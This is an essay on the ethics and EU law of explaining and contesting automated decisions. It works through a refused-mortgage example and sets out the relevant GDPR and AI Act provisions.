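In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva (2023) uses the point about institutions against Maclure, at least for lower-risk medical AI. If institutions can compensate for the opacity of doctors, they can do the same for software. Ethics boards review clinical trials, regulators assess safety and efficacy, and public health systems decide whether a tool is worth its cost. These steps all produce reasons the public can examine. Norman Daniels and James Sabin's widely used standard for rationing healthcare requires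 public decisions, relevant reasons people can be expected to accept, opportunities to appeal, and regulation to guarantee the other three. Da Silva argues that none of these requirements rules out opaque AI.

Da Silva also imagines a tool that has worked safely for a long time in many populations. An explanation method then produces an odd account of which inputs mattered. Da Silva would investigate but keep the tool in use, since patients do better with it than they did before.

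I think this reply succeeds for the decision to adopt a medical system. Any citizen can assess a reason such as "trials show that it misses half as many cancers". But a patient can turn down a recommended treatment, while someone who has been refused a loan or a benefit has no such choice. An opportunity to appeal is also of little use to a person who can't find out anything about her own case. So the reasons for adopting a system may not be enough to justify a particular refusal, and Maclure's argument is stronger for banks and benefits offices than for hospitals.

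### Explanations as a means of planning

Kate Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. She argues that people need explanations to pursue their goals within a system of rules, and to get mistakes or unfairness corrected afterwards.

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* isolates the first of these needs with an imaginary system, GOV-1, that selects applicants for all government jobs. GOV-1 is fair and more reliable than any alternative. Rejected applicants can ask to have their applications reconsidered without AI, and the government is accountable for mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers in its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or a place on an exchange programme, or whether it was a mistake to give up her role in the student union. She therefore has less control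 over her life, even though the selection is fair.

She needs to know which differences between applicants reliably affect the result, and access to GOV-1's workings would not help her. Researchers could look for these differences using only its inputs and outputs. They might find, for example, that people without a degree almost never succeed.

Huang and Grote (2026) summarise several criticisms of Vredenburgh's view in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Taylor doubts that explanations of algorithms capture what made the difference to a decision, and would focus on the algorithms' effects on society. Karlan and Kugelberg deny that there is a right to explanation. Critics who deny this right object that it would demand more transparency than we expect from existing institutions. Grote and Paulo argue that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge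 to use the explanations. They would have independent institutions check that models are safe. Explanations can also help people game a system, which is usually easier for people who are already privileged.

These are good objections to explaining every model in detail to everyone, but weaker ones to telling people the main requirements, as employers already do in job advertisements. Independent testing could protect the student from a bad system, but she would still not know what to study. Huang and Grote similarly object that the critics' alternatives leave out the individual's agency.

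### Following one refused mortgage

Someone who wants to overturn a past decision needs different information from someone planning for the next one. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. In practice, the person also needs someone with the power to revoke it. Huang and Grote require only evidence strong enough to trigger a review, not evidence strong enough to overturn the decision.

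In one of their examples, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. To add some numbers, suppose she earns €4,000 a month and her monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, would be €1,400. Her ratio is 35%, below the bank's limit of 40%. But the bank's records still show payments of €400 a month on a car loan she has repaid, so the system calculates €1,800 / €4,000 = 45%.

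The bank sends Aisha a counterfactual explanation, saying that it would have approved the mortgage if she had earned €4,500. This is true of the system, since €1,800 is exactly 40% of €4,500, but it does not reveal the error and might persuade her that she needs a better-paid job. The bank could also have said, correctly, that it would have approved a ratio of 40% or lower. Aisha could then have worked out that something was wrong, but she does not get to choose which explanation she receives.

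Huang and Grote suggest a simpler solution, in which the bank asks Aisha to check the data it holds about her. She notices the car loan and sends proof that she has repaid it. Her proof triggers a review, and the bank corrects the record and runs the application again. The ratio is now 35%, and the system approves the mortgage. Aisha's challenge succeeds because she has access to her data, without any explanation of how the model works.

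If Aisha's records were correct but she suspected discrimination, access to her data would not be enough. She would need to know whether the system would have approved her if she had been a man, or white, with everything else unchanged. She can't act on such counterfactuals, so a search for changes she could make will leave them out. The bank also has an incentive not to provide them. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call it "explanation hacking" when decision-makers select the explanations that serve their own interests.

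Checking one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. The system might still refuse Aisha if only her race or only her sex were different, but approve her if both were. If each characteristic has just one alternative, three characteristics give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

Even the right counterfactual may need supporting evidence. Employers rejected Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs on the basis of personality tests, which led to a discrimination lawsuit. Knowing that a better test score would have got him an interview would have helped his case. But he also had to show that his condition had lowered his score and was not relevant to the work. Behm had reports from previous jobs showing that it had not affected his performance, but the same counterfactual might be no use to an applicant without such evidence.

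A challenge can also fail when the explanation is good. Suppose that Aisha is still paying off the car loan, but will make the last payment in two months. The bank tells her that the ratio was decisive, and she replies that it will soon fall from 45% to 35%. She is arguing that a generally sensible rule is a poor guide to her case, not that the data are wrong or that the bank discriminated against her. If the reviewer may only correct the data and run the system again, the bank will refuse her again, so she needs a reviewer who can make exceptions.

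Huang and Grote discuss a medical version of this complaint. A system predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have made this prediction if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a good reason to think the prediction is wrong, but only if he knows enough medicine to see why.

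Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to a system, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and the subject. This would shift some power from the bank to Aisha, who could test her suspicions directly. The number has to be limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. Case workers would also be expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable. The proposal would help Aisha more in testing her suspicion of discrimination than in requesting an exception, which depends on the reviewer's authority.

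### What EU law requires

European law divides these needs among several provisions. The table separates access to information, an explanation of how a decision was made, and reasons that support the decision.

| Provision | Who benefits | What they can expect | Kind of duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 (personal data) | The person the data describe | A copy of the data | Access | May 2018 |
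| GDPR, Article 15 (automated decisions) | The person affected | An account of how the system used their data | Explanation | May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person affected | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | A procedure | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Information for interpreting and using its output | Access, in a usable form | December 2027 for credit scoring |
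| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Explanation, including some reasons | August 2026 on its wording |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its right of access would let Aisha discover the outdated car loan, and another article entitles her to have the record corrected. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such a decision because of a contract or her consent, she can ask for a human to intervene, express her point of view, and contest the decision.

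Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention an explanation. The preamble does, but the preamble is not binding, so lawyers long disputed whether the regulation contained a right to one. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The court held that Article 15 gave her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision.

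The Court interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy the right, because neither would be concise and intelligible. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

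A company can comply without showing that its decision was right. But it could not comply just by giving the kind of justification that Babic and colleagues defend, which need not match how a system reached its decision. The Court also suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and can have the same weakness. Aisha's bank could truthfully tell her the effect of a higher income without revealing that its records were wrong.

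The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy and known limitations. They owe these duties to Aisha's bank, and the article doesn't entitle Aisha herself to anything.

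Article 86 does give her the right to ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22, it clearly covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. It also comes closer to a duty to give reasons, because the bank has to say what the decision was based on, including anything an employee added. But the bank does not have to show that these were good reasons. The article covers only certain listed uses of AI. Most diagnostic systems are not listed, because the Act classes them as high-risk through the rules for medical devices, so a patient would usually have no right under Article 86.

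Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, moves Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement does not cover the part of the Act that contains Article 86, so on its wording that article already applies. However, it gives people rights only where a system is high-risk, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. A bank could therefore argue that it owes Aisha nothing under Article 86 until December 2027, although its duties under the GDPR already apply.
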